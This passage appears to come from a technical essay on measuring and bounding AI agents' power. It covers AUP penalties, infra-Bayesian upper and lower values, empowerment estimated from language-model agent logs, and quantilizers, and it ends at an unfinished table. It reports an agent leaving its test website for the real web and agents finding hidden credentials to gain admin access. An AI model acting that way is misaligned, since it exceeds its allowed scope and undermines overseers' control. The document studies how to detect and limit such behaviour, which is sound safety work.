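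Features can represent every possible answer to within 0.1 and still give the agent almost no help in finding the right one. Suppose each situation's features are a random direction in a space of about 17,000 dimensions, so that any two are almost at right angles. Using the features of the rewarded situation as weights then gives a value of 1 for that situation and between −0.1 and 0.1 for the rest. Du and colleagues show that the number of attempts needed to find the reward can still grow exponentially with the number of choices, even if the agent knows everything about the tree except the location of the reward.

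This result applies to learned attainable utilities. If an auxiliary goal rewards getting past the password, its true attainable utility is 1. An agent that has tried a million wrong passwords has seen only zeros, so fitting weights to its data would give an estimate near 0. The result does not apply if the designers write out the auxiliary reward function and the agent can plan with a correct model, because the agent could then compute the attainable utility.

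Du and colleagues prove a similar result for models in which each transition probability is nearly right. Errors of one in a million in each probability can add up to an L1 distance of 1 across a million possible next states. Du and colleagues note that efficient algorithms exist if the total error per transition is small, which the simulation lemma also requires.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show what is possible if the agent accepts a larger error. They first consider a single choice among many actions, where trying an action reveals its exact value. Their method picks about $4d\ln\ln d+16$ actions to try, fits the weights to the results, and estimates every action's value to within

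$$e\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{2d}\bigr).$$

Neither expression depends on the number of actions. With 1,000 features and $e=0.001$, about 7,750 trials are enough to estimate every value to within 0.046 and to find an action within 0.092 of the best. Finding an action within 0.002 of the best can take more than $10^{13}$ trials in the worst case. In this simple setting, the difference between two estimates in an AUP penalty would be off by at most 0.092 per auxiliary function.

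Over many steps, the guarantee is much weaker. Lattimore and colleagues prove that if the learner has a simulator in which it can try any action in any state, the learned policy's loss is at most a constant times $e\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $d=100$ features, $e=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 100 times the constant, and the highest possible value is also 100.

In ordinary prediction, where a learner only has to predict well on average for cases drawn from the same source as its data, the approximation error does not grow with the number of features. A good average score on past cases is therefore weak evidence about attainable utility, which depends on the best available action.

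Lattimore and colleagues' method also has to examine the features of every action before selecting which to try. An action missing from the agent's list has no features, so the method never tries it, and $e$ does not include the error from omitting it.

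## Upper and lower bounds on power from incomplete models

Every hypothesis so far has been a complete environment, with a probability for each observation after each action. A hypothesis can also specify only some properties of the environment and leave the rest open. It then allows a set of environments, and the agent can calculate the smallest and largest values across the set. If the true environment is in the set, the true value lies between these bounds, even though the agent has no exact description of that environment.

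### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, considers a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it. The other bits may follow a pattern too complex for the forecaster to compute, so all of its complete hypotheses may be false even though the rule about repeated bits is true. Kosoy represents the rule as an incomplete model, the set of all probability distributions over sequences that obey it. The set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members.

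An incomplete model can also stop an agent's beliefs from wandering the way they did in the example of a terminal that works on a random half of all days. Suppose that agent replaces its two hypotheses, 30% and 70%, with a single incomplete model in which the probability that the terminal works on any given day is between 30% and 70%. This range includes the true probability of 50%. The largest scaled penalty it allows is always 0.245, which is above the true scaled penalty of 0.175 and keeps the agent from going to the desk for a reward of 0.15.

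Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models (under a mild regularity condition), some forecaster's predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true process satisfies. This holds even if the process chooses the unconstrained bits in response to the forecasts. In the proof, the forecasts are prices in an imaginary betting market, where each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets are profitable if the model is true. The prices prevent the gamblers from making a net profit as a group, so each gambler can win only a limited amount, and the forecasts cannot keep violating a true model. This convergence is weaker than merging of opinions because it makes forecasts reliable only over a limited stretch of the future.

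Ordinary Bayesian learning with a very large class can also learn some rules of this kind. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a blog post, cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a Bayesian mixture over all programs. If every second bit always has the same value, the mixture learns this even when the other bits follow no computable pattern. The post describes it as an open question whether the mixture also learns the rule when every second bit only has a fixed probability of being 1.

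### Acting on the lower expectation

In 2020, Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, extended incomplete models from forecasting to acting. Their theory, infra-Bayesianism, keeps ordinary probabilities where the agent has them and treats everything else as Knightian uncertainty, which means uncertainty without probabilities. The agent rates a plan by its lower expectation, the smallest expected value over everything the hypothesis $M$ allows:

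$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_M[f]=\min_{\mu\in M}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

The agent then picks the plan with the highest lower expectation. Diffractor and Vanessa use the name Murphy for whatever chooses the worst allowed environment. Real environments are rarely that bad, and in a better one the agent does better than its guarantee.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, state the guarantee precisely. Each hypothesis $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. The true environment is consistent with $M$ if, after every history, the real distribution for each action is in $M(a)$. That distribution may change from round to round and may depend on what the agent did earlier. An agent that learns the class well earns, on average and in the long run, at least about

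$$\max_{M\ \text{true}}\ \max_a\ \min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r],$$

where $r$ is the reward. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the most useful one counts. If one true hypothesis guarantees 0.4 per round and another 0.6, the agent gets at least about 0.6.

For tasks that restart every $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Appel and Kosoy show that the total shortfall over $T$ episodes grows no faster than $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under this bound, reducing the average shortfall to a tenth takes about 100 times as many episodes, compared with 1,000 times as many under the best earlier bound. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

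The guarantee holds only if the true environment is consistent with at least one hypothesis in the class. This condition is weaker than realizability, because a hypothesis can be true without fully describing the environment. The class must also be learnable, which means some way of acting has low regret under every hypothesis in it, provided the agent is patient enough.

Irreversible traps can make a class unlearnable. In the blog post's example, the agent's first move sends it to heaven or hell forever, and the move that leads to heaven under one hypothesis leads to hell under the other. If the agent picks that move with probability $p$, it ends up in hell with probability $1-p$ under the first hypothesis and $p$ under the second, so its chance of hell is at least 1/2 under one of them. A finite-state class is learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does.

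The desk example also contains a trap, since the agent ends in one outcome permanently. The example would become learnable if everything reset each morning. But irreversible actions are the most important ones for a penalty on power to prevent, and this guarantee doesn't cover them. The bounds below require no learning, only that the true environment is in the set.

### Why a penalty needs the upper value

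Lower expectations protect an agent from disappointment. A penalty on power has the opposite purpose, and it needs an estimate that the agent's real power cannot exceed. Let $V^\pi_e$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$. If the true environment is among those that $M$ allows, then

$$\max_\pi\min_{e\in M}V^\pi_e\;\le\;V^*_{\text{true}}\;\le\;\max_{e\in M}\max_\pi V^\pi_e.$$

The left-hand side is what the agent can guarantee without knowing which environment it is in. The right-hand side, the upper value, is what it could achieve if the environment were as favorable as $M$ allows and the agent knew how to use it.

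Suppose that under $M$, waiting leads to A or B, and the desk gives access to the same two outcomes and up to seven others. Murphy would leave out the seven, so the average lower value at the desk is 2/3, the same as after waiting. An agent that calculated its AUP penalty from lower values would get zero, the same as the agent that has never considered the terminal. A model that only lacks some actions also gives a lower bound and fails in the same way. The average upper value at the desk is 9/10, which gives the true penalty of 7/30.

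Subtracting one upper value from another is not safe in general. If $M$ allows up to seven extra outcomes at the desk and, separately, up to seven after waiting, both upper values are 9/10 and the difference is 0. The true penalty is still 7/30 if only the desk has them. The agent should calculate the whole penalty within each allowed environment and then take the largest result:

$$\overline{\mathrm{PENALTY}}(s,a)=\max_{e\in M}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|Q^e_{R_i}(s,a)-Q^e_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\bigr|.$$

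An infra-Bayesian agent's usual worst-case rule can account for the largest penalty if the penalty is part of what the agent maximises. When the reward for the job is known and SCALE is fixed, reward minus penalty is smallest in the environment with the largest penalty, so the rule treats that environment as the worst case.

The order of averaging and maximising also affects the upper bound. Suppose exactly one of the outcomes C to I is behind the desk, and $M$ doesn't specify which. In any single environment the agent has three outcomes to choose from, so its average attainable utility is 3/4. If the agent instead picks the environment with the highest attainable utility separately for each goal, it counts the best of all nine outcomes each time, and the average rises to 9/10. Both are valid upper bounds, but 3/4 is tighter.

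### Caution and usefulness at the desk

Suppose the model allows at most $k$ extra outcomes at the desk and none after waiting. The average upper value at the desk is then $(2+k)/(3+k)$, and the bound on the average penalty is

$$\frac{2+k}{3+k}-\frac23=\frac{k}{3(3+k)}.$$

Dividing by the SCALE of 2/3 gives $k/(2(3+k))$. With $\lambda=1$, the agent goes to the desk only if the job there gives a reward greater than this.

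| Limit on extra outcomes, k | Average upper value at the desk | Bound on the average penalty | Scaled bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 7 | 0.900 | 0.233 | 0.350 |
| 20 | 0.957 | 0.290 | 0.435 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.324 | 0.485 |
| No limit | Tends to 1 | Tends to 1/3 | Tends to 1/2 |

For a reward of 0.2, the agent goes if $k$ is 1 and stays away if $k$ is 3 or more. With no limit, the penalty bound is 1/3 for every action that might open up new outcomes, whether or not it does. The exception is doing nothing, which always has zero penalty.

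Suppose the job at the desk is one of 100 similar jobs, each with a reward of 0.2, and only the desk has anything hidden. An agent with no limit on $k$ computes a scaled bound of 0.5 for each job and does none, so it misses the rewards from 99 harmless jobs. Reducing $\lambda$ to just below 0.4 would let it do those jobs, but also the one at the desk. No value of $\lambda$ can separate the desk from the rest, because the bound is the same for all of them. The designers would need a reason to set $k$ to 0 for the other 99 jobs.

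The bound has a ceiling only because average attainable utility cannot exceed 1. If waiting leaves $n$ outcomes within reach instead of two, the ceiling is $1-n/(n+1)=1/(n+1)$. For an agent with 99 known outcomes, unlimited hidden outcomes add at most 0.01 to the average. This makes the agent less timid, but it also means the average barely rises when an action adds an outcome that a few goals value highly. Empowerment has no ceiling, because its upper value at the desk, $\log_2(2+k)$ bits, grows without limit as $k$ increases. A penalty on that upper value would therefore rule out every action that might have unknown effects, whatever the reward.

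### Optimism about listed and unlisted actions

R-MAX already uses upper values. Brafman and Tennenholtz's optimistic starting model in effect takes the incomplete model "anything may follow an untried action" and assumes the best outcome that model allows. This optimism attracts the R-MAX agent to untried actions, whereas a penalty based on the same optimism would keep an agent away from them. Unlike an R-MAX agent, a penalised agent can't reduce the estimate by trying the action without risking what the penalty is meant to prevent.

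If the agent's list of actions includes the terminal's seven commands and the agent has tried none of them, the optimistic value at the desk is 1 and the penalty bound is 1/3. If the list omits the commands, the agent eventually tries every action on its list, and then the optimistic value falls to 2/3 and the penalty bound falls to zero.

Models that use intervals instead of exact probabilities have the same gap. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, give upper and lower limits for each transition probability and reward, which defines a set of MDPs with the same states and actions. The later *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* describes an algorithm that calculates the narrowest interval containing a given policy's value in every MDP in the set. To find the best policies, the agent can assume either the least or the most favorable MDP in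 the set. Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes*, show that the calculation is a contraction under either assumption, so repeating it brings the estimates steadily closer to a single answer.

Suppose the agent's goal is outcome C, which has utility 1, and a command on its list produces C with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4 per try. With ten tries, its attainable utility is between $1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$ and $1-0.6^{10}\approx0.99$. A penalty should use the upper bound. If the command is missing from the list, the method gives 0 for both bounds.

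Designers could cover unlisted actions by adding a placeholder action, "something else", to every state, whose result is unspecified within some limit $k$. The placeholder raises the upper value. If its worst allowed result is no better than the agent's other options, the lower value stays the same, so an agent that acts on lower values has no reason to choose the placeholder. But the designers must know that the list is incomplete, and the penalty depends on the $k$ they choose.

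### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a working agent of this kind. It stores its beliefs as a finite set of pairs, each made up of a weighted probability distribution $\lambda\mu$ and an offset $b$ (this $\lambda$ is a weight, not the strictness of the AUP penalty). A pair rates a plan with return $f$ at

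$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b,$$

and the agent uses the lowest rating in the set.

The offset keeps the agent from abandoning a good plan halfway through. Diffractor and Vanessa use a fair coin to explain why. The agent sees how the coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 for either answer if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best plan is always to say "tails", which guarantees an average of 0.5. Saying "heads" when the coin lands heads would guarantee only 0.25.

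Suppose the coin now shows heads. An agent that only updates each environment finds that either answer could earn 1 or 0, so both look equally good. The infra-Bayesian agent also counts what the other branch would have contributed, 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Its worst case is then 0.5 for saying "tails" and 0.25 for saying "heads", as in the original plan.

Aryal and colleagues first confirmed that the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when it has no Knightian uncertainty. They then gave it two slot-machine arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change at every step. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst, it loses 0.3 per pull compared with the other arm, whereas a Bayesian agent whose prior favours the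 first arm can lose 0.5. This comparison somewhat favours the new agent, because the Bayesian agents had priors concentrated on single corners of the allowed region. As Aryal and colleagues point out, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

In the main experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-looking arm also had a chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is the total expected reward lost compared with a policy that knows the true world.

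| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

Worst-case reasoning helped a great deal when the Bayesian prior was badly wrong, made no difference when the prior was right and most worlds were risky, and raised median regret about a hundredfold when most worlds were safe. An agent that pulls the worse arm 100 times in a safe world has a regret of 40.

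Aryal and colleagues call the 1% prior severely misspecified, but the problem is still realizable in the sense used so far, because the agents' hypotheses include both kinds of world. The experiment shows what happens when a true hypothesis has a low prior. It does not test an agent whose model class excludes the true environment.

The agent handles only stateless problems, in which nothing carries over from one choice to the next except what the agent has learned. It also needs finitely many outcomes and a small set of hypotheses, and even then its regret grows in proportion to time. POWER and the AUP penalty depend on sequences of actions, so this agent cannot calculate them for an ordinary MDP. One could treat each complete plan as a single action, as Appel and Kosoy do for episodes, but four actions over ten steps give about a million action sequences.

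The design can represent one kind of influence that ordinary models leave out, because a hypothesis can let the result depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. Aryal and colleagues tested this on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor reads the agent's policy and puts 10 dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a visible dollar behind. The agent was told the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and it left the dollar whenever the accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. A job applicant whose source code the interviewer can read has the same kind of influence, and a model of this type could represent it if the designers thought to include it.

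### Missing probability as ignorance

AIXI's hypotheses can leave some probability unassigned, because programs may stop producing output. One interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating it as ignorance about what happens next. A hypothesis $\nu$ then stands for the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least the probability $\nu$ gives it, so the missing probability may go to any continuation of the history.

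To calculate a value, they use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value to probabilities that don't add up. For a utility function $u$ that is never negative, it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db,$$

and it equals the smallest expected utility over the set. For example, suppose a hypothesis gives A and B a probability of 0.3 each and leaves 0.4 unassigned. The agent's goal values A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, and the possible outcomes include one worth 0 and one worth 1. The assigned part contributes 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3. The Choquet integral puts the missing 0.4 on the worst outcome, so the value is 0.3. Putting it on the best outcome gives the upper value, 0.7. One can also find the upper value by integrating $1-u$ and subtracting the result from 1.

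Wyeth and Hutter prove that if rewards are never negative and can be 0, the Choquet integral of total discounted reward equals AIXI's standard value, because the worst continuation gives no further reward, as death does. Treating an ended sequence as death or as ignorance leads to different values when the lowest reward is above 0. In one example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives 2, but each use of action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the sequence. With a discount of $2^{-t}$, always choosing action 1 has value 1. Always choosing action 2 has value 2/3 if an ended sequence means death, but 4/3 if it means ignorance, because the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step. The agent therefore favors the riskier action under the ignorance interpretation, even though that interpretation assumes the worst continuation.

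The upper value from this construction would not be a safe bound on power, because it allows for only as much ignorance as there is missing probability. If utilities are between 0 and 1 and a hypothesis leaves 0.01 unassigned, the upper and lower values of a plan can differ by at most 0.01. The error in the desk agent's model is much larger, since it underestimates average attainable utility by 7/30. A hypothesis whose probabilities add up to 1 allows for no ignorance, however wrong it is. Wyeth and Hutter also say that their interpretation does not by itself justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a principled way to fill in the missing probability instead.

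### Objections and replies

An infra-Bayesian agent can still assign probabilities to its hypotheses, which is the reply to a common objection that worst-case reasoning is too cautious. A commenter on Diffractor and Vanessa's post illustrates the objection with a gambler who can't rule out a meteor coming through the ceiling, and who might therefore spend the time on tearful goodbyes. Suppose the agent gives 95% to "the slot machines work as usual" and 5% to "anything could happen". Under the second hypothesis, the meteor comes in the worst case whatever the agent does, so that hypothesis has little effect on which action is best.

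This reply works for an agent choosing how to gamble, but not for a penalty on power. Suppose the agent at the desk assigns 95% probability to "nothing is hidden here" and 5% to "there is no limit on what is hidden". Weighting by these probabilities lowers its scaled bound from 0.5 to 0.025, so it goes to the desk for a reward of 0.2. But 0.025 is not an upper bound if the second hypothesis is true. To keep the bound, the agent would have to take the maximum over all the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out, which would make it too cautious again.

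The blog post on performance guarantees raises a different objection, that the general guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak" because they set a lower bound on total reward but barely constrain individual actions. In its example, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, which is more good luck than any of its hypotheses can explain. Its total reward now exceeds the guaranteed amount, so the theorem would still hold if the agent touched the stove and lost the surplus.

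One commenter replies that sensible algorithms would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made it worth trying, as when early chemists mixed substances to see what would happen. The commenter agrees that the regret bound alone does not rule out the behaviour, and proposes a stricter requirement, but then finds that it doesn't work as stated.

Partly correct hypotheses do limit the damage. Suppose a bad observation carries a loss of 1 and occurs at every step whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1. About 60.8% of numbers are square-free. The agent has no hypothesis for this pattern, but it has one under which steps divisible by 4 or 9 are good and Murphy is free at the other 66.7%. If the agent has low regret under that hypothesis, it can't have a habit that adds more than the difference between these percentages, a loss of about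 0.059 per step, when it sees the square-free pattern. Otherwise Murphy would gain by producing that pattern. This weakness doesn't affect the upper value, which depends on what the set allows and not on how the agent behaves.

The set can also leave out the true environment. Suppose the designers set $k$ to 3, but the terminal gives access to seven extra outcomes, and the job at the desk is worth 0.3. The scaled bound is 0.25, so the agent goes to the desk, although the true scaled penalty is 0.35. Appel and Kosoy argue that incomplete models may be much easier to specify and learn than full ones, and a designer can always widen the set. A set containing every environment must include the true one, but its bound of 0.5 stops the agent from doing any of its 100 jobs.

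The agent also cannot find the right $k$ by waiting, because its observations while waiting are the same for every $k$. A fourth extra outcome would refute a limit of 3, but the agent would see it only after using the terminal. The limit has to come from someone who knows what is behind the desk, or from a search with a known chance of finding whatever is there.

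## Bounds and estimates that do not use the agent's own model

People can assess an agent's power by observing what it achieves, without relying on its model's predictions. These observations give a lower bound on what the agent can do, but no upper bound on what it might do later. Designers can limit the risk if they control how the agent picks its actions and already know a safe way to behave.

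### POWER for agents that plan imperfectly

Because POWER counts even policies that the agent would never find, such as one that picks the winning lottery ticket, Turner and colleagues also define a second version. It uses a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would follow, roughly the best one it knows about. The measure is the average value of these policies,

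$$\mathrm{POWER}^{\mathrm{pol}}_D(s,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma)\Bigr],$$

where the average runs over the reward functions $R$ in $D$ and over the next state $s'$. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER. The agent's model affects which policy pol returns, but the real environment determines what that policy is worth. A wrong model can therefore lower the score but can't raise it above true POWER.

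In their example, an agent starts at a fork and has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions in each state. At the fork, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to final state 1 and half to final state 2. On the right, one action leads to state 3, another to state 4, and all the rest to state 5. An agent that tries actions at random soon learns how to reach states 1, 2 and 5, but will almost certainly never learn how to reach 3 or 4. With uniform rewards and a discount rate close to 1, the scores are as follows.

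| Agent | At the fork | On the left | On the right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Partly informed, cannot find states 3 and 4 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Fully informed | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The partly informed agent has more power on the left, although ordinary POWER is higher on the right. Turner and colleagues conclude that a limited agent can gain power by improving its policies as well as by moving to a better state.

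In the desk example, an agent that doesn't know about the terminal scores 2/3 at the desk. If it learns the terminal's commands, its score rises to 9/10, although the environment hasn't changed. A penalty on this measure would therefore apply when the agent learns the commands, not when it walks to the desk, so the agent would already be at the terminal before it was penalized.

False beliefs can also make an agent score lower than an ignorant one. Suppose the terminal is disconnected, the agent believes it works, and any command leaves the agent in outcome A. For seven goals in nine, the agent tries to reach one of outcomes C to I but gets A, which is worth 0.45 on average for those goals. For the other two in nine, it gets the best outcome, worth 0.9 on average. Its score is 0.55, compared with 0.9 in its own model and 2/3 for an agent that knows only about A and B.

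Testers could estimate this measure by giving the agent random goals and recording how well it does. In the original desk example, 1,000 goals would give a standard error below 0.01. The result would be a good estimate of what the agent can achieve now and a lower bound on true POWER.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) also allows for imperfect planning. It defines a measure of people's power that a robot tries to increase, with parameters for how rational people are and what they believe about each other's behaviour. The accuracy of the robot's estimate therefore depends on whether those parameters are right.

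### Empowerment estimated from recorded behaviour

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure the influence of language models that act by writing text, for example to operate a website. They use "effective empowerment",

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\bigl[I(a_t;s_*\mid s_t)\bigr],$$

where $s_*$ is a state some random number of steps after the action $a_t$. Whereas ordinary empowerment takes a maximum, this measure uses the actions that the agent's own policy $\pi$ produces.

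The obvious way to estimate it is to count how often each action leads to each state. This works badly with text, because a counter treats two descriptions of the same state as different states. Song and colleagues therefore turn the text into lists of numbers that are similar for similar meanings. They then train networks to pick out the observation that really came later from a set of observations from other runs. One network sees only the current observation $o_t$, and the other also sees the action. The difference between their scores for a later observation $o_*$ is approximately

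$$\log\frac{P(o_*\mid o_t,a_t)}{P(o_*)}-\log\frac{P(o_*\mid o_t)}{P(o_*)}=\log\frac{P(o_*\mid o_t,a_t)}{P(o_*\mid o_t)}.$$

The estimate is the average of this difference. If the action helps to identify what came later, the agent had some influence over what came later. Each network's training objective is a lower bound on mutual information, but the difference between the scores is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Some published estimates are negative, even though true mutual information cannot be negative.

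Song and colleagues checked the estimates against directly calculated values in two text-based games, a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The rank correlation between the estimates and the calculated values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means the same order. When they varied the wording of the observations, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for the new method.

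They then compared effective empowerment with task reward in two more realistic settings: WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on copies of websites, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service with software tools.

| Setting | Rank correlation with task reward |
| --- | --- |
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and shop administration | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: shopping | Roughly flat |
| WebArena, all four domains together | 0.39 |
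| τ-bench: airline | Same order for all three models |
| τ-bench: retail | Reversed |
| τ-bench, both domains together | 0.71 |

The airline result is weak evidence because three models would fall into a given order by chance one time in six. In the retail domain, the smaller models invented many invalid commands and got many different error messages, which counted as influence. Simpler measures, such as the number of different states an agent visits, did worse overall.

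The method failed as a measure of capability in one case that is useful for measuring power. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5 did poorly but scored high on empowerment. In 40% of its runs, it had left the test copy of Reddit for outside websites, such as the real Reddit. Song and colleagues consider the estimate inflated because these visits didn't help with the task. But the agent did have access to the outside web, and the estimator registered the effects even though no one had listed that route beforehand.

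In another test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. A monitor could use such a jump in estimated empowerment to flag an agent that is gaining access. The same model without memory never logged in, so its records contain no jump, although the password was on the same hidden page.

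### Why the records give no upper bound

Mutual information between an action and anything else can't exceed the uncertainty in the action. An agent that always does the same thing in a given state therefore has an effective empowerment of 0 bits there, whether it always waits or always goes to the desk and uses the terminal to get outcome C. Song and colleagues give their agents many goals so that the agents' actions vary.

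Effective empowerment can also fall while the options stay the same. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. The rules of both games and the maximum over all policies did not change. A better prompt or a newer model could recover the difference.

Even if an agent uses a new route, the average may hardly change. Suppose an agent at the desk chooses A and B equally often, so its effective empowerment is 1 bit. If it starts choosing C in 1% of cases, its effective empowerment rises only to 1.07 bits, while its true empowerment at the desk is still 3.17 bits.

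Testers can, however, use the records to put an upper bound on how often a policy uses a route. If 1,600 independent runs contain no use of the terminal, they can be 95% confident that this policy uses it in fewer than about 0.2% of such runs. This bound holds only if testers can recognise the terminal's use, and only while the agent and its circumstances stay the same. It is more useful if the designers can also limit how far a new agent departs from the recorded behaviour.

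### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed such a limit at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $p$ over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to $p$. If there are 100 equally likely actions and $q$ is 0.1, it picks one of the ten best, each with probability 0.1 instead of the 0.01 it has under $p$.

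Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property that makes this useful. The quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ for an action is either 0 or at most $p(a)/q$, since all it does is discard the other actions and scale up the rest. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac1q\sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

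The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that no other strategy with this property has higher expected utility. This is because each action can have a probability of at most $p(a)/q$, and the quantilizer gives the best actions that maximum.

The agent's model is used only to rank actions, and the bound holds however wrong the ranking is. The agent never has to calculate $c$, so $c(a)$ can be the true power that an action adds, counting losses as 0, even if the power comes through a route that no hypothesis in the agent's class describes. If an action drawn from the base distribution gains unwanted power with probability one in a million and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer's action does so with probability at most one in ten thousand. The bound also covers power that the agent gains by building or persuading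 another agent, if $c$ includes it.

In the earlier example of 100 similar jobs, only the one at the desk has anything hidden, and the agent with no limit on hidden outcomes did none of the jobs. If a person given these jobs would choose the desk once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ chooses it at most once in 1,000 times and otherwise does one of the harmless jobs. We can calculate this bound without knowing how many outcomes are behind the terminal.

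The bound can be exact. If gaining power helps with the task, the risky actions are likely to be in the top fraction, where each action is exactly $1/q$ times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base distribution (apart from any action on the boundary). A smaller $q$ makes the agent more effective but increases this factor.

### The need for a safe base distribution

The bound is useless if the base distribution is not safe enough. With a base risk of 1% and a $q$ of 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is only bounded by 1. If the agent at the desk starts from a uniform distribution over the nine outcomes, the base distribution uses the terminal seven times in nine. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that many procedures other than exact optimisation, including quantilizing from a uniform base, also tend towards power.

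A base distribution that imitates people is more promising, but its safety is hard to verify from records. To be 95% confident that the risk per run is below one in a million, designers would need about three million runs without an incident. The actions would also need to have the same effects when the agent takes them as when people do. A message that has no effect when an employee sends it might have one when a trusted AI system sends it.

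Carey proves that the guarantee fails if a strategy gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under the base distribution, because nothing then limits how bad that action can be. Many methods that combine imitation with reward have this weakness, since a high enough reward can outweigh any dissimilarity to human behaviour. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, every exact action has zero probability under the base distribution, so an agent that always picks one exact angle has no guarantee, however ordinary the angle is.

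The bound also requires a cost that can't be negative, so a base distribution that is harmless only on average is not enough. Suppose half of a person's ordinary actions raise their power by 1 and half lower it by 1. The average change is 0, but if losses are counted as 0, the average gain is 1/2. A quantilizer with $q=0.5$ could select only the actions that raise power and gain 1 every time. According to MIRI, quantilizers work badly when the ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

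Carey tested quantilizers on three small simulated tasks with a misleading reward. In one, the agent was meant to make a one-legged robot hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. Quantilizers outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning in all three tasks, but imitating all the demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilizing in two of them. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations and only approximated the distribution that the guarantee covers. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers have not tested most methods of this kind, including quantilizers, in frontier AI systems.

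### Repeated choices

A quantilizer that makes many separate choices takes the increased risk each time. The table uses the earlier figures (a base risk of one in a million per choice and a $q$ of 0.01) and assumes the risks are independent.

| Number of choices | Chance that the base distribution ever gains unwanted power | Upper bound for the quantilizer |
| --- | --- | --- |
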